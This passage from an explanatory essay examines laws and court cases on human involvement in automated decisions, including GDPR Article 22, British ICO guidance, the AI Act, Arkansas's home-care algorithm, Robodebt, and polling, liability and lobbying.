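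The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let a lender avoid the rule by having an employee press the button. The EU's highest court (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's description of lenders who nearly always refused applicants with poor scores. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

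This is close to a test of who has real authority, but it leaves lenders a way to avoid it. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers consider the score important but rarely decisive on its own, and a lender can support that claim by having an officer also look at payslips. To test the claim, a court would need enough of the lender's records to see whether the payslips ever changed the result.

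Even when people win under Article 22, they may not get a human decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. The court found that human involvement in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain them. The drivers gained information they could use in a further dispute, but the ruling did not return fraud investigations to people.

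The article may still change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early 2026 compromise text among member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October the member states agreed on their position on the wider package of reforms and prepared to negotiate with the European Parliament.

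### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that British law used to prohibit most automated decisions but has allowed them since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards and a right to challenge them. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

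A decision now counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the software's result without considering whether it is appropriate does not meet this test. Neither do people who helped design the scoring, because they did their work long before the applicant appeared. The hospital managers who told radiologists to accept a program's readings may have used good judgement, but under this test they were not involved in the decision about any particular scan.

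In one of the ICO's cases, a manager uses software that marks job applicants red, amber or green. She has been trained to review every score, but she reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the decisions on green applicants as human but the red rejections as fully automated, even though she clicked the button.

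Many real employers seem to work like this. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports on more than 30 employers that volunteered to discuss their hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that many were probably making fully automated decisions. The regulator wrote to 16 organisations, which have committed to acting on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). The ICO had not formally investigated, and its recommendations did not require anyone to return decisions to people.

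Employers may instead automate openly, provided they tell applicants, let them challenge the result and offer human review on request. This takes much less staff time. If a firm receives 400 applications and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours. If the firm automates and 2 per cent of applicants ask for a review, the reviews take 40 minutes. The rule therefore gives busy employers a good reason to admit that software makes their decisions, which helps applicants who want to complain but does little to restore the recruiter's judgement. The regulator must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, expected later in 2026 according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026).

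### The AI Act and American care denials

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, education and lending as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is an unusual requirement in a law.

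The article does not generally require a person to make or confirm each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn a recruiter about over-reliance but can't control whether her employer expects her to finish 40 shortlists in a day.

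Article 14 does not yet apply, so it cannot have returned any decisions to people. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Several American states have passed narrower laws on refusals of medical care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI but reserves decisions on medical need for a doctor or another qualified professional. Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical need. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. These laws would not help the patients in the nH Predict case, however, because federal law largely prevents states from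 regulating Medicare Advantage plans.

A doctor can also sign a denial with almost no review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed 300,000 denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had matched the claims against a list of approved tests, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account. A law requiring doctors to read the patient's records would forbid this, but it would be harder to catch a doctor who opens the records for a minute and always agrees with the software.

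| Rule | What it asks for | How an organisation could comply on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by automation alone, with exceptions | An officer checks one more document and follows the score |
| British rules | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards | A manager opens every file, writes a note and follows the score |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can understand and override | Staff take a course and never press the override button |
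| California's care law | A clinician's decision on medical need | A doctor opens the records and accepts the recommendation |

Regulators could check whether human review is more than a formality by demanding records of how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the AI. Those records would reveal a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case, but they would help less with one who spends five minutes and always agrees.

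### Who pays for an agent's mistake

At present, a firm that uses an AI system usually pays for the system's mistakes, at least when they harm a customer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Reporters soon noticed that the chatbot was no longer on the airline's website, though such a small award is unlikely to be the only reason.

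The firm often can't pass the loss on to its vendor. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to what the customer paid over the previous year, so a bank that pays $100,000 a year for AI lending agents might recover no more than that after a $5 million mistake. Courts may let victims sue the vendor directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose screening software several employers had used. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed some of the discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

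The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not negligent. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, none of which a person normally suffers when an AI system wrongly refuses them a job or a loan. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI.

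Some insurers are excluding AI risk, while others sell cover for it. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. The insured company would still bear the cost of errors up to the rate it expected when it bought the policy.

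How insurers charge for cover affects whether a firm keeps its reviewers. In the earlier example, errors cost $20 per case on average, review costs $6 and catches every error, and the firm bears half the loss. Without insurance, the firm keeps its reviewers because errors would otherwise cost it $10 per case. If it buys insurance that pays 80 per cent of its share for a fixed premium, dropping review saves it $6 per case and costs it only $2 in errors, so it has a financial reason to drop review. If the insurer instead charges $8 more for each unreviewed case, which is what it expects to pay out, dropping review again costs the firm $10 per case, and it keeps the reviewers.

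An insurer that sets prices this way could do more than many regulators, because it has its own money at stake. But it cares about the number of errors, and it may accept automated tests in place of human reviewers if the tests work as well. If a bank's credit committee stops thinking for itself, nobody can easily claim compensation for that, so insurers have no reason to charge for it. Liability therefore protects better against careless automation than against accurate automation that displaces human judgement.

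### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas provides home care to disabled people through Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to decide how many hours of help they needed. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced an algorithm. A nurse still visited and asked a long list of questions, but the software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category, which determined their hours. The nurse could no longer add hours for someone who plainly needed them.

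*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, a 2018 article by Colin Lecher in The Verge, describes an algorithm's effect on Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet. The state cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32. Others went without baths, sat in soiled clothes or developed worse sores. The state said the new system was fairer because nurses had been inconsistent, and some people did gain hours.

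Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at the charity Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued on behalf of people who had lost care. He collected results he considered absurd, such as an assessment that recorded no foot problems for a man because he had no feet. The litigation also revealed that a software company had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes, and that faulty coding for cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, mostly too few. Nurses and patients had not found these errors because they could see the total hours but not how the software had calculated them.

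In early 2017 a state judge temporarily blocked the algorithm for the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. In May 2018, a little over two years after the department began using the algorithm, the judge stopped its use altogether because the department had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it. When the department tried to bring the algorithm back under an emergency rule, he blocked that as well.

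In 2019 the state switched to a system in which nurses again set the hours, but used a table of standard times for each task. An outside company, Optum, assessed eligibility. The lawsuit returned some judgement to the nurses, though less than they had before 2016. The department might have been able to keep its algorithm if it had announced it properly.

### Robodebt

Australia used its Robodebt scheme to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office held only yearly totals. When the income people reported didn't match those totals, officials used to investigate, often by asking employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016 an automated system sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and staff no longer checked each case first.

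If people did not supply old payslips, the system divided their yearly income evenly across the fortnights, which gave the wrong answer for anyone with irregular work. For example, suppose a worker earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The system would record her income as A$500 in every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it would calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits, and bill her for A$2,600 that she did not owe.

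A Federal Court judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Many people paid because they no longer had the payslips to disprove the debts. Families of people who killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to a royal commission (a public inquiry), which reported in 2023. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way would probably be unlawful.

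Individual appeals did not stop the system. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings, so no higher court considered the question. The people who had appealed got a human decision, but the department kept using the method for everyone else.

Campaigners collected the stories of people with false debts, and Victoria Legal Aid took test cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the government cancelled the woman's debt before the court could rule. In November 2019, just over three years after the full launch, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in Deanna Amato's case that her debt was unlawful. It announced refunds in May 2020. The government also settled a class action brought by victims for A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to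 pay another A$475 million.

### Why today's AI may be harder to undo

Both systems were simple enough for outsiders to analyse. A lawyer could use a pocket calculator to show a judge Robodebt's mistake, and De Liban could trace how a single answer affected someone's hours. An AI agent that reads a whole file and weighs it differently each time has no fixed formula to check. It will give reasons if asked, but they may not describe how it reached its answer.

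The harm was also easy to see. Thousands of people received a letter or lost hours of care, and each knew which department was responsible. A better system makes fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people have a strong case to bring to a lawyer. Someone excluded by an AI-written lending policy may never learn that the policy exists. Each government also ran a single system, which one court order could stop. But if 200 banks buy lending agents from four vendors and a court rules against one bank, the others can still argue that they use theirs differently.

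The two governments also had no competitors. Arkansas could go back to slower assessments without losing disabled residents to a more automated state, but a bank that goes back to slower loan decisions may lose borrowers to a rival.

Modern systems are easier to change in one respect, because a bank can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon, while Arkansas needed programmers to fix its coding errors. This helps a bank that knows what is wrong and wants to fix it, but the bank still needs people who can tell whether the new instructions are better.

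Whether the shift can be reversed may depend most on whether people are ready to take over. Arkansas still had its nurses, and Australian officials knew how to read payslips. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, and lowered nearly 40 per cent of them. Pupils protested, and the government reinstated the teachers' grades after four days, the fastest reversal of this kind. It could act so quickly because the teachers' grades were already on file.

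### What the public wants

Those protests show that public anger can return a decision to people, and recent polls suggest that such anger is widespread. In November 2026 Teslo published results from a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans. In her wording, 68 per cent "want humans making all major decisions", 67 per cent view an AI-run future negatively, and 59 per cent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Fifty-eight per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

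These questions are about distant and dramatic possibilities, and the answers may depend on how the pollster describes them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is hard to reconcile with majority support for the button. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accused an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI of testing messages for the Democratic Party. That criticism does not concern the November poll, but it is a reason to check whether other polls find the same result.

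Some polls have found public opposition to AI making important decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, wanted AI kept out entirely. The participants came from a non-random online panel, though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent had little or no such trust.

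Most people seem to want a human involved even if AI is more accurate. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about reading medical scans if AI were proven to be more accurate than a person. Only 3 per cent would rely on AI alone, and 81 per cent wanted AI and a human together.

Many people also distrust AI companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent thought the companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace workers, and the same share thought they were trying to gain more power. But 68 per cent thought they were trying to make tasks easier. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes became less favourable this year after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

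Dislike has not stopped people from using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 72 per cent had used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024, and 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. An employee who opposes AI in hiring may still have to use it to write job advertisements. She can't change this alone, but voters might be able to through regulation. In the survey, 59 per cent of respondents wanted strict regulation, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans.

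Their demands, however, are quite easy to meet formally. In the same survey, 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring as long as it did not make the final decision. The manager in the ICO's example, whose applicants are sorted into red, amber and green, makes every final decision. A politician could promise that a human will always decide, pass a law requiring a human signature, and satisfy most voters without changing who has real authority.

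### Lock-in

Returning a decision to people costs more the longer an organisation waits. Suppose human lending would save the invented bank $1 million a year in bad decisions and cost $400,000 more to run, a net gain of $600,000. If the loan officers are still on the staff, the changeover might cost $300,000 and pay for itself in six months. After ten years, the bank would have to close its lending desk for two years while it recruited and trained an entire staff. If that cost $12 million, the same gain of $600,000 a year would take 20 years to cover it, and few boards would agree to that.

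The Arkansas and Robodebt cases took between two and four years. That is soon enough in this example, but a dispute that begins only after the last loan officers retire would come too late. Jedlička expects lock-in to entrench rules as well as machines. A rule that made the bank keep a few working loan officers from the start would cost much less than an order to rebuild that staff later.

A bank may also struggle to leave its vendor, because the vendor may hold the records of past decisions and the bank may have built its other software around the vendor's agents. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year in cloud computing, in which firms rent computers and software over the internet. From January 2027 an EU law, the Data Act, will forbid cloud providers from charging customers to leave. Such rules can stop a vendor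 from imposing bad terms, but they mainly help a bank to replace one company's agents with another's.

### Lobbying

Companies that profit from automation can also try to prevent or loosen the rules. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies wrote to the EU asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and the EU later granted a 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems. The delay might have happened without the letter, because the Commission was also concerned that the technical standards firms needed were not ready. In the United States, investors and executives including OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules over differing state laws.

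Companies that call for regulation also lobby over its terms. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. The bill was about dangerous models, not loans or care denials, but a vaguely worded override could give companies grounds to challenge state laws that its drafters did not intend it to cover.

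States have made most of the American rules on AI decisions, so a broad federal override would remove many of them at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop one such proposal, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California and Texas, which rarely agree politically, have both restricted the use of AI to deny care, even though health insurers are experienced and well-funded lobbyists. Patients who had lost their care could tell legislators exactly what had happened to them, but someone harmed by a bank's AI-written lending policy would find that much harder.
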